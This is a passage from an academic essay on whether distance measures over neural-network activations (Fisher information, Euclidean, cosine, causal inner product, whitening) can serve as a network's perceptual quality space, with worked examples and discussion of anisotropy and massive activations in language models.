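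Picozzi also ran something close to the rewriting test on ten models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. He measured the Fisher distances between each model's next-word predictions for pairs of texts from a shared set, then compared how the models ranked the pairs from near to far. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for these output distances and 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. Picozzi then randomly changed the coordinates of the hidden activations in ways that left every prediction the same. Agreement between models on activation distances fell steadily, while agreement on output distances did not change.

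Quality-space theory requires this stability under rewriting. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that predict the same language well have to assign similar probabilities to the next word. Picozzi proves that accurate prediction forces their output distances to be similar.

### Adding up small differences

Fisher information measures small differences, so building a whole space from it requires assuming that small differences add up to large ones. Color science has made this assumption since the nineteenth century, but recent experiments have put it in doubt.

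*Proximity matters* (Brainard, 2022) explains the main experiment, by Roxana Bujack and colleagues. In a Riemannian space, the distance between a dark gray and a light gray must equal the sum of their distances to any middle gray on the shortest path between them. Participants saw three shades of gray at a time and judged which of two was more like the third. The researchers fitted two models to these judgments. One forced the distances to add up, and the other first passed each distance through an adjustable curve. The second model predicted the judgments substantially better, and its fitted curve was compressive, meaning that people judged a large difference to be smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. Bujack and colleagues call this effect diminishing returns.

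Brainard finds the test compelling but raises two caveats. Bujack and colleagues assumed that the line of grays is a shortest path, which is plausible, since a detour through pink would be strange, but they didn't establish it. They also pooled the answers of online participants, and a pooled result may not hold for every individual. The second caveat matters especially for quality-space theory, in which perceivers are tested one at a time.

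In a news item from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bujack suggested that an added function might shrink the long distances. If the same compressive curve applied everywhere, we could apply it to the summed distances without changing which of two pairs is further apart. Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, tested this with 755 participants on two other lines through color space, from green to pink and from blue to orange. They found diminishing returns on both lines, but a curve fitted to one line predicted judgments on the other less well. A single curve is therefore not enough, because how much a large difference shrinks depends on where it is in color space.

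One way for Rosenthal to defend summed JNDs is to say that the finding concerns judgments of large differences, which play no part in his definition of similarity. This reply is consistent, but if large ratings shrink by different amounts in different regions, his shortcut of mapping the space from similarity ratings will give a somewhat different shape than summing JNDs does. The reply also leaves the space less able to explain why colors look as alike as they do.

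Another reply is that a space can lose additivity and still keep much of its geometry. Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, derive hue, saturation and lightness from perceived similarity alone in a space that isn't Riemannian.

There is also some evidence that medium differences follow the pattern of small ones. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) asked eight observers to adjust a disk until its color was notably different in quality from the ring around it, which takes a change about ten times the discrimination threshold. They measured the regions within this limit around 35 colors. The larger regions were mostly also larger by the standard formula for color differences (rank correlation 0.91), but those around grays were roughly three times larger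 than the formula implies. About 1,000 to 2,000 such regions fill the colors that a screen can display, while estimates based on JNDs run into the millions. Koenderink and colleagues describe these as counts of one space at two resolutions. That is right if small steps add up to medium ones in the same way everywhere, but their result for grays suggests that this is only roughly true.

Measuring distances in a network doesn't require similarity judgments, but we still have to choose between summing small differences and comparing stimuli directly. Suppose a network names the color of a light, and as the light changes from red to yellow, its nearly certain answer changes from "red" to "orange" and then to "yellow". Each of the two stages has a path length of about 3.14, the largest possible distance between two distributions, so the whole path is about 6.28 long. If we compare the two ends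 directly, by the shortest route through all possible distributions, red and yellow are only about 3.14 apart, the same as red and orange. Picozzi's tables contain direct distances of this kind. They stop growing once two stimuli never get the same answer, just as an observer's success rate stops growing at 100 percent. Summing the small steps preserves the order of the colors, which direct comparison loses, and this is a good reason to sum.

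The sum depends on which stimuli are allowed along the way. With plain lights, the only path from red to yellow may run through orange. With arbitrary images, there is probably a path that avoids orange, because an adversarial change can take an ordinary classifier from almost any label to almost any other without passing through a third. The shortest path between any two confidently labeled images would then be about 3.14, and every label would be equally far from every other. To recover a color space, a researcher would have to restrict the path to changes of color. That restriction fits the theory, which orders perceptible properties and not whole images, but it means that the network's weights and outputs don't fix the large distances by themselves.

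### Which noise, which output, which prompt

All of these metrics need some source of uncertainty, since a deterministic network with exact outputs has no JNDs. Three choices give the following distances in the worked network, with D's second unit and the standard deviation of any Gaussian noise both set to 1.

| Source of uncertainty | A to B | A to C | C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the answers | 0 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
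| Gaussian noise on the logit for "yes" | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise on both hidden units | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Sampling makes A and C further apart than C and D, and noise on the logit reverses the order. Noise on the hidden units gives the straight-line distances again, including the 8 units between two stimuli that the network answers identically. So whether Fisher information rules out the measure that failed the match test depends on where the noise is added.

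Sampling is the least arbitrary of the three for a chatbot, because the Gaussian noise exists only in the researchers' calculations.

The distances also depend on which output a researcher measures. Wang and colleagues use the probabilities of the next word piece, as does Picozzi. By this measure, two prompts that both make "The" nearly certain as the next piece will be almost in the same place, even if the full replies have quite different meanings. A metric on whole replies would separate them, but there are so many possible replies that researchers could only estimate it from samples.

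The metric describes one activation in one context, so the same step may change the answer to one question but not another. Picozzi averages the metric over a set of reference prompts. The model changes he derived this way carried over to new prompts and disturbed behavior on the reference prompts less than straight-line methods did. Averaging suits this kind of editing better than it suits defining a quality space. A step that matters for one question in a hundred has a short average length, but the network can still detect it if success on one fair task is enough for discrimination. The greatest length across prompts would probably be closer to what the theory requires.

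## Euclidean and cosine distances between activations

To use Fisher information, a researcher has to choose a source of noise, an output and a set of prompts. It is much simpler to measure distances between the activations themselves. For activations *x* and *y*, with one number per unit, the Euclidean distance is

√((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the two activations, *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …, by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The activations (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 1, although they are about 12.7 units apart.

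People who use Euclidean or cosine distance often assume that it gives the network's own similarity space, so that two inputs are alike for the network to the extent that their activations are close. Demin and colleagues assume this when they use Euclidean distance in their design for a sentient machine. Cosine similarity is more popular for measuring similarity of meaning, because its users think an activation's direction matters more than its length.

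### Rescaling a hidden unit

The first premise of the argument against the assumption is the rewriting test, under which two versions of a network have the same quality space if they make exactly the same discriminations.

The second premise concerns the ReLU, a very common type of hidden unit that outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If we divide a ReLU's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to the sum) by ten, its output falls to a tenth. If we then multiply its outgoing weights by ten, the next layer receives exactly what it received before. This works for any positive factor and for each unit separately. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the only invertible linear changes that carry through a layer of ReLUs in this way are such rescalings, reorderings of the units, and combinations of the two. Reordering the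 units changes neither Euclidean nor cosine distance.

The third premise is that rescaling changes both measures, as the example network shows. Its activations are A = (1, 1), B = (1, 9) and C = (3, 1), and none of the changes below affects its answers.

| Version of the network | Euclidean, A to B | Euclidean, A to C | Cosine, A and B | Cosine, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
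| Second unit divided by ten | 0.8 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| First unit divided by ten | 8 | 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.982 |

In the original network, C is A's nearest neighbor by both measures. Shrinking the second unit makes B the nearest by Euclidean distance, and shrinking the first makes B the nearest by cosine. Neither measure gives the network's quality space, because under either one A's nearest neighbor can change while every discrimination stays the same.

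The argument also works if the network uses its second unit. Suppose the read-out gave that unit a weight of 0.1, so that the probabilities of "yes" were 0.75 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.96 for C. We could still divide the unit's activation by ten and raise its outgoing weight to 1 without changing these probabilities, and A's nearest neighbor would again change from C to B.

Euclidean distances in a ReLU layer are generally like distances between people computed from their height and weight. Whether Ann is closer to Bob or to Carol may depend on whether we record height in meters or millimeters. If we multiply one unit's activations by a million, the order of the distances will depend almost entirely on that unit. A layer of 1,000 units could therefore have 1,000 quite different orders, and the network's behavior would give us no reason to prefer any of them.

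Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the general principle in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If rewriting a network preserves its function but changes a quantity computed from its activations, that quantity is a property of the particular weights and not of the network's function.

### Similarities that training leaves arbitrary

One reply is that nobody rescales units at random, and that training may settle on sensible scales. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines whether it does in a simple kind of recommender system, which learns a list of numbers for each user and each item and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their lists.

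Suppose a user has the list (2, 1) and two films have the lists (3, 4) and (3, −4). The user's scores for the films are 10 and 2, and the films' cosine similarity is −0.28, so they look dissimilar. If we multiply the second number in every user's list by ten and divide the second number in every film's list by ten, the scores are still 10 and 2, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.97.

Whether training favors one of these versions depends on the penalty that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of lists, it is the same for both versions, and the choice is arbitrary. Steck and colleagues show that when the lists have as many numbers as there are items, one permissible version gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero, although its predictions are just as good. If the penalty applies to each set of lists separately, training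 determines a single version, apart from rotations, which leave cosines unchanged.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different patterns of cosine similarity between items. The first kind of penalty is of practical interest, since they cite earlier experiments in which models trained with it predicted new data better than models trained with the second.

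These results concern linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test this.

### What weight decay favors

Deep networks commonly train with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of all the squared weights and so resembles the penalty that gave unique cosines. Let the incoming weights of a ReLU have length *a* and its outgoing weights length *b*. Multiplying the unit's value by *c* makes its share of the penalty

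*c*²*a*² + *b*²/*c*²

which is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Training with weight decay therefore favors one scale for each unit.

Weight decay would make Euclidean distance a better measure in the worked network. The second unit's outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights add to the penalty without improving any answer, and weight decay would shrink them towards zero. The activations for A and B would then move closer together, as the match test requires. Cosine similarity would become a worse measure. With the second unit at zero, A, B and C lie on one line from the origin, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 1, although the network can tell C from the other two.

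Balanced weights still don't make distances match discriminations exactly. Suppose one unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 2, and another has incoming and outgoing weights of 0.5. If the input to each rises by 1, the activations change by 2 and 0.5, and the output score changes by 4 and 0.25. The first change is 4 times as large as the second in Euclidean distance, but 16 times as large in its effect on the output. So weight decay changes distances in the right direction, but not by enough.

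There is also an objection of principle to using these distances, because an engineer could change them by rescaling the units after training without changing any of the network's answers. Quality-space theory gives no reason to think that the qualities would change. Yao and colleagues consider the reply that training produced only this one network, so its geometry is a fact about it. They accept this but describe it as a fact about those weights and the training procedure. Anyone who claims more has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs. There seems to be some stability, since the activation distances of Picozzi's language models partly agreed, though less than their output distances did.

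### The main activation stream of a transformer

The defense is stronger for transformers. Their main activations, usually called the residual stream, are a running list of numbers for each word piece. Each block of the network computes something from the list and adds the result back. In most current designs, the block first normalizes its input, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides the list by its overall magnitude and then usually multiplies each number by a learned gain.

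We can rotate this whole stream and undo the change later, but we can't do the same after rescaling one coordinate. Rescaling changes the length of the activation vector by a different factor for each input, so the normalization step divides by the wrong amount, and no fixed adjustment to the next weights can correct it. Rotation leaves the length unchanged. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes rotating the word embeddings and everything a block writes to the stream, then applying the opposite rotation wherever a block reads from it. This keeps every output the same if we first move the learned gains into the weights that follow them, a move that *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains is exact. If the gains stay where they are, the symmetries that *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport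 for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates.

None of these changes affects Euclidean distances or cosines. We could also double everything written to the stream, and the normalization would cancel the doubling almost exactly. Doubling would double the Euclidean distances but leave the cosines and the order of neighbors unchanged. The argument from rescaling therefore doesn't apply to the residual stream the way it does to a ReLU layer.

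Cosine similarity has a further advantage at the end of the stream. The last normalization discards the state's size, so a state and its double give the same predictions, and cosine similarity correctly treats them as identical. Size matters earlier in the stream because it affects how far a block turns the state. If a block adds (0, 4) to the state (4, 0), the result lies at 45 degrees to the first axis. If the state is (8, 0), the block reads the same direction and again adds (0, 4), but the result lies at about 27 degrees.

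One limit of the defense is that some models, such as GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the list before dividing. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) both become (−1, 0, 1) after the subtraction, so later blocks process them identically. An engineer could therefore make a block add a constant to every number in the list, with a different constant for each input. This would change both Euclidean and cosine distances without changing any of the model's answers. Subtracting the average before measuring distances solves this problem.

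A more serious limit is that the symmetries of an architecture include only rewritings that keep the architecture. An engineer could add one operation that stretches the residual stream after one block and another that reverses the stretch before the next. The new model would have a slightly different architecture and different distances, but it would make the same discriminations. The rewriting test must allow this change, because it requires only that the discriminations stay the same. Distances in the residual stream are therefore properties of the model given its architecture, which is better than being properties of one set of weights but less than the theory requires.

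Stability under rewriting doesn't establish that a distance matches the network's discriminations either. Wang and colleagues found that steps of equal Euclidean length in the activations of ordinary transformer language models have unequal effects on the models' predictions.

### The causal inner product

After the last normalization, the stream is no longer protected from rescaling. The model then only takes the dot product of the final state with each word piece's output vector to get that piece's logit. If we multiply one of the last normalization's gains by ten and divide the corresponding number in every output vector by ten, no prediction changes, unless the model uses the same vectors for reading words as for predicting them.

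In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that, at this layer, any invertible linear change to the output vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged if the final states undergo the compensating change. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't by itself select a way of measuring lengths and angles. Park and colleagues therefore look for another principle for choosing one.

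Their principle concerns concepts, such as the difference between male and female or between English and French. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show for gender and language. The direction of a concept is the typical difference between output vectors for pairs such as "king" and "queen". A causal inner product measures angles in a way that puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

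To find one, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a causally separable one. Learning that the word is French, for example, shouldn't tell us whether it refers to a man or a woman. They derive a family of inner products from this assumption and choose its simplest member. The product of two directions *g* and *g*′ is

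*g*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *g*′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. A linear change to the output vectors changes the covariance in a way that cancels exactly, so this product passes the rewriting test for every such change. It isn't the only one that would. In a space of *d* dimensions, the requirement of right angles leaves *d* quantities undetermined, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for fixing them.

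Of 27 concepts tested in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, all but the part-whole relation had a consistent direction. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of causally separable concepts were nearly at right angles. The Euclidean inner product also did surprisingly well in this model, though it gave the difference between frequent and infrequent words a large overlap with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not capture the relations between concepts, while the causal one still did. Euclidean angles can therefore seem meaningful in one language model and fail in another.

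Critics doubt that right angles are good evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern turns up practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles anyway, and rescaling by the covariance can add to the effect. This weakens the evidence for the product but doesn't affect its stability under rewriting.

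Park and colleagues' product also gives a distance between the final states of two inputs, which is closer to what a quality space needs. The squared distance is the variance of the logit differences across the vocabulary, with every word weighted equally. Fisher information also uses the variance of logit changes, but weights each word by its probability. In the worked network, the causal distance is half the difference in the first unit. It is 0 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 1.5 between C and D, the stimulus with a first-unit value of 6. It correctly puts A and B together, but it places C further from D than from A. Someone who saw only sampled answers would find C and D harder to tell apart than A and C, because the network is nearly certain of "yes" for both C and D. A space based on the causal product would also give words that a model would never choose as much weight as those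 it is deciding between.

This isn't a problem for Park and colleagues, who were looking for a geometry that respects the structure of meaning. They leave the intermediate layers to future work.

### What a linear read-out could use

Perhaps the best argument for ordinary distances is based on what they let a later computation do. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that several measures researchers use to compare whole networks are equivalent to the following procedure.

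1. Record the activations of a layer in each of two networks for the same set of stimuli.
2. Assign a target number to each stimulus at random.
3. For each network, find the linear read-out (a weighted sum of the layer's units) that best reproduces the targets, subject to a penalty that keeps the read-out small.
4. Measure how well the two read-outs agree, and average the result over many random sets of targets.

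Penalizing the size of the read-out's weights gives linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which stays the same under rotation and uniform scaling but can change under uneven stretching. Penalizing how strongly the read-out responds gives a measure from canonical correlation analysis, which stays the same under any invertible linear change. Euclidean geometry therefore matters to a read-out that has to keep its weights small. Harvey and colleagues suggest that in a brain, such a limit could reflect the resources needed to build and maintain strong connections.

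Their measures compare networks, but the same reasoning also explains what the distance between two stimuli means. A read-out needs weights of length at least 1/*r* for its output to differ by 1 between activations that are *r* apart. In the original hidden layer of the worked network, a new read-out would need weights of length at least 0.125 to separate A from B by 1, and at least 0.5 to separate A from C by 1. If the read-out's signal contained noise of a fixed size and its weights could not grow, it would separate A from B more reliably than A from C.

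The limit on the weights is essential. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the direction that represents a feature in the activations can be almost at right angles to the direction a probe uses to read it. The two have to line up closely only if both have lengths near 1.

This is a good defense of Euclidean distance as a measure of the information that a layer makes easily available, but a weaker defense of it as the distance in a quality space. A quality space belongs to a perceiver, and the network in the example has no read-out that separates A from B. Although the theory is about capacities and the network could learn to use its second unit, it would have the finer space only after that training, as in perceptual learning. Harvey and colleagues also average over every possible target equally, whereas an actual network has particular read-outs. They mention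 fixed sets of targets as a direction for later work.

### Distances that the network itself computes

The objection about missing read-outs doesn't apply if a network uses a similarity measure in its own computation. Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words, comes close to this. For each word, the network computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much information passes from the second word to the first. The network is therefore comparing its own states, as Paßler and Doerig require for exploitation. The network in the worked example never does this.

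But attention uses the dot product between a query and a key, and it doesn't follow that distances among keys have the same status. The arithmetic is the same as in the film example, with queries in place of users and keys in place of films. Yao and colleagues point out that any invertible linear change to the queries of an attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run in parallel) leaves every query-key dot product the same if the keys are changed to compensate. The cosine between two keys, however, can change a great deal. A common way of encoding word positions, called RoPE, reduces this freedom without removing it.

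Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys whose cosine similarity to other keys is too high. KeyDiff could discard the keys for different words in two versions of a model that have identical outputs. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works well in practice, but they do dispute that cosines among the keys explain what the model computes.

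We can still derive a similarity between keys from how attention uses them. Two keys are alike for a head if every query the head produces gives them nearly the same score. This is the old solution to the problem of colors that look the same, which compares colors by what each one matches. The similarity stays the same under any change to the keys and queries that preserves their dot products. It orders words only within one head, and that head's scores may have little effect on the network's final answer. It is a better candidate for the quality space than cosine similarity between keys, but researchers would still need to check it against the network's discriminations.

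Cosine similarity has this status in systems that compute it. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the arbitrary rescaling disappears if a model's embeddings must have length 1. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity then also rank neighbors identically. This is right for a model that normalizes its activations before comparing them, because stretching one unit would change the comparison and therefore the answers. For example, if an image-search program ranks pictures by the cosine similarity of their activations, rescaling a unit could change which picture comes first. Normalizing a finished network's activations from outside doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because cosine similarity already normalizes them and still reversed the order of A's neighbors in the worked network.

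## When a few directions dominate the distances

In the example network, the second hidden unit accounts for most of the Euclidean distance between activations, even though the answers don't depend on it. Large language models have a similar imbalance. Their activations are usually anisotropic, meaning they spread mostly along a few directions, and those directions can determine which inputs are neighbors.

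### Measuring anisotropy

The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations. A researcher runs a model on ordinary text, picks *n* pairs of words at random, and computes

(1/*n*) Σ cos(*x*, *y*)

where *x* and *y* are the activations of the two words in a pair at one layer. If activations pointed equally in all directions, the average would be close to 0. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined 21 models and found averages between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers it compared. At 0.99, two words with nothing in common look almost identical.

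One large shared value is enough to cause this. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding a third unit that equals 10 for both raises it to 0.99. Such a constant pushes every cosine towards 1, but the remaining units still determine which words are neighbors. If a unit's value instead varies widely from word to word, that unit determines the neighbors.

The average cosine is an imperfect measure of spread. If the activations form two tight clusters of equal size, around (10, 0) and (−10, 0), nearly all the spread lies along the first axis. But cosines are near 1 within a cluster and near −1 between clusters, so they average about 0. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore pairs the average cosine with IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is distributed across all dimensions.

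### A handful of units

The cosine similarity of two activations is a sum with one term per unit, so we can calculate each unit's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for four language models with 768 units per layer, using 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia. They removed the three units that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining units could predict.

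| Model, final layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest unit | Variation still predictable without the top three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 76% | 23% |
| BERT | 0.37 | 69% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 66% | 30% |
| XLNet | 0.88 | 97% | 2% |

In XLNet's final layer, one unit averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Cosine similarity in that layer therefore depends almost entirely on that one unit. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions about Euclidean distance.

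They next tested how much these units affect the models' predictions by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring the change. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the units that dominated the cosines barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a unit's influence on the cosines and its effect on the predictions was smaller in BERT. Many of the dominant units responded mainly to periods or to the first position in a text.

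This result doesn't hold for dominant units in general. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlying units, less than 0.0001 percent of a model's parameters, significantly disrupted six models of the BERT family. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examines the last layers of eight newer models, where between 4 and 38 units had extreme values for most inputs. Setting those units to zero lowered next-word prediction accuracy by 5 to 19 percentage points in six of the models and by less than half a point in the other two. Zeroing the same number of random units never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the extreme units raised the probability of very common words, such as "the".

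So a unit that dominates the distances may be nearly irrelevant to the output or quite important to it, and we can't tell which from its size.

### Whether anisotropy is a defect

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a fault, because it spoils comparisons. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how twelve models arrange emotions by cosine similarity. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had an average cosine of 0.997, and its arrangement correlated with those of the other models at only 0.17 to 0.25. Correlations between models with less crowded activations were typically 0.74 to 0.92. When all the cosines lie within a fraction of a percent of 1, rounding errors may decide their order.

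Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity formulas on 19 text encoders, using sentence pairs that people had rated or labeled. In the nine encoders where a single unit held more than 1 percent of the total variance, the best alternative to cosine had a rank correlation with the human labels 0.055 higher than cosine's. The best formulas there limit the influence of large values, for example by comparing only the rank order of the units. In the other ten encoders, the best alternative gained 0.001. Removing the dominant directions restored most of the agreement with human labels that cosine had lost, although Parupudi notes that this also removes whatever else those directions carry.

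A more even spread doesn't always help, though. According to *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024), a perfectly even spread rules out the clusters that a simple classifier needs. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening made LLaMA2's text representations almost perfectly even but didn't necessarily improve their performance.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found anisotropy in transformers trained on images and audio, and also studied untrained layers, so the statistics of language can't be the whole explanation. But attention isn't necessary for anisotropy. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the raw states of a small Mamba model, which processes text without attention. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting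 Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, attribute anisotropy partly to training, which in their experiments concentrated its adjustments on a few directions.

A third view is that anisotropy comes from clusters. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) found that representations of invoices became almost perfectly isotropic once the researchers subtracted each cluster's average. If the clusters are categories that the network distinguishes, the dominant directions carry the distinctions it makes, and evening them out would damage the quality space.

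Most of this dispute is about usefulness or agreement with people. For a quality space, the question is whether the dominant directions affect what the network can tell apart, and that can't be determined from the amount of anisotropy or its cause.

### Very large activations in current models

The most extreme values in language models are called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as values above 100 that are also at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values met this definition, and they appeared only at the first word piece and the first period or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

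When Sun, Chen and colleagues set those four values to zero, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the values to their usual averages instead didn't change accuracy, so the model depends on the values being present but not on how they vary between inputs. The use test in quality-space theory concerns that variation, because a value that is the same for every input can't distinguish inputs. Timkey and van Schijndel, and Macocco and colleagues, set units to zero, which removes both the usual value and the variation, so their results may overstate how much the variation matters.

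Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long activation can make a text's activations look anisotropic as a whole. They measure anisotropy by the share of the total squared length that lies along the single strongest direction. If a text has 100 word pieces, and the first has an activation of length 1,000 while the rest have activations of length 1, that share is at least 99.99 percent, even if the other 99 point evenly in all directions. When they blocked the step that creates the long activation in Llama 3 8B, the text's activations stayed much more spread out through the later layers.

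Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that, in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 percent of the word pieces in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first in a text. One or two early blocks add these activations, and late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. In the layers between, the affected word pieces have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another.

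For example, the states (2000, 1, 0) and (2000, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999998. If a late block subtracts 2,000 from the first unit, they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. A researcher who measured the middle layer would conclude that the network treats the two inputs as the same, but its final layers could still separate them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch. Adding an extra normalization step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and a further variation cut it to 92. Neither change made the models worse at predicting text. So models that predict about equally well can have very different distances in their middle layers. Under the rewriting test, we would expect this of a structure that isn't the quality space.

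*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the values to one layer and reports that partly masking the resulting state slightly improved performance. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to a single unit, whose position is fixed for each model. It is less clear why training produces the values, but *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links them to resistance to small adversarial changes in the input.

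### Four corrections

Each of the common corrections assumes something about which differences matter.

- **Centering** subtracts the average activation from every activation. It assumes that what all inputs share is irrelevant to their similarity. It changes cosines but not Euclidean distances.
- **Standardizing** also divides each unit by its standard deviation. It assumes that a typical variation in one unit matters as much as a typical variation in any other.
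- **Removing top components** means centering and then deleting the few directions with the most variance. It assumes that those directions hold nothing of interest.
- **Whitening** rotates the centered activations onto their directions of greatest variance and divides each direction by its standard deviation, as *WhiteningBERT* (2021) does for sentences. It assumes that all directions matter equally, including combinations of units.

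After whitening, the squared distance between two activations is (*x* − *y*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *y*), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) points out that many whitening transformations are valid for the same data. They differ only by rotations and reflections, so they all give the same distances.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardizing, centering, removing seven components, and ranking the units. Standardizing brought the models' similarities closest to human ratings of word pairs, even in late layers that had seemed to lose information about meaning. Centering alone did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant units also varied a lot. These results are good reasons to standardize before comparing a model with people, but human ratings don't define the model's own space.

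Removing high-variance components assumes that they are uninformative, which is no safer than the opposite assumption. In one group of models in the 21-model comparison, two directions held 98 percent of the variance, whether the layer had 1,024 units or 5,120. Probes could still decode a text's language from the remaining directions.

### The corrections in the worked network

The first hidden unit has a standard deviation of 0.94 over the three stimuli, and the second has a standard deviation of 3.77. Standardizing turns A into (−0.71, −0.71), B into (−0.71, 1.41) and C into (1.41, −0.71).

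| Version of the activations | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or centered | 8 | 2 | 8.25 |
| Top component removed | 1.04 | 1.98 | 0.94 |
| Standardized | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 |
| Whitened | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Fisher path length in the output | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

None of the corrections puts A and B in the same place, so all of them fail the match test. Standardizing makes A equally far from B and C. Removing the top component, which holds 96 percent of the variance, comes closest for A but leaves B nearer to C than to A.

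Whitening discards the original shape. It makes the points spread equally in every direction, and only an equilateral triangle does that, so any three activations in this layer that aren't in a line would give the same result. Whitening the activations of 1,000 photographs in a layer of 4,096 units also normally leaves every photograph equally far from every other. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) shows that whitening removes information even when the inputs outnumber the dimensions.

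Standardized distances also depend on which stimuli the researcher includes. If we add stimulus D, with activation (6, 1), the first unit's standard deviation rises to 2.05. The standardized distance from A to C falls from 2.12 to 0.98, and C becomes A's nearest neighbor, even though the network and its responses to A and C have not changed.

The corrections help with the rewriting test. Dividing a unit's values by ten no longer affects standardized distances, and whitened distances stay the same under any invertible linear change to the layer. But deleting the unused second unit still changes these distances. The distance from A to B would drop from 2.12 to 0, though the answers would not change.

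### When spread and use agree

The whitened distance between two activations is zero only when they are identical along every direction that varies. Whitening therefore can't merge stimuli whose activations differ only in a direction that the network ignores, however many stimuli we use. The same is true of standardizing.

The two can agree when every direction in the activations affects the network's output. Suppose the later layers compute scores by multiplying an activation by a weight matrix *W*. The squared difference between the scores for activations *x* and *y* is then (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*W*ᵀ*W*(*x* − *y*). This is proportional to the squared whitened distance if *W*ᵀ*W* is proportional to Σ⁻¹, which requires the network to respond more strongly to directions in which its activations vary less.

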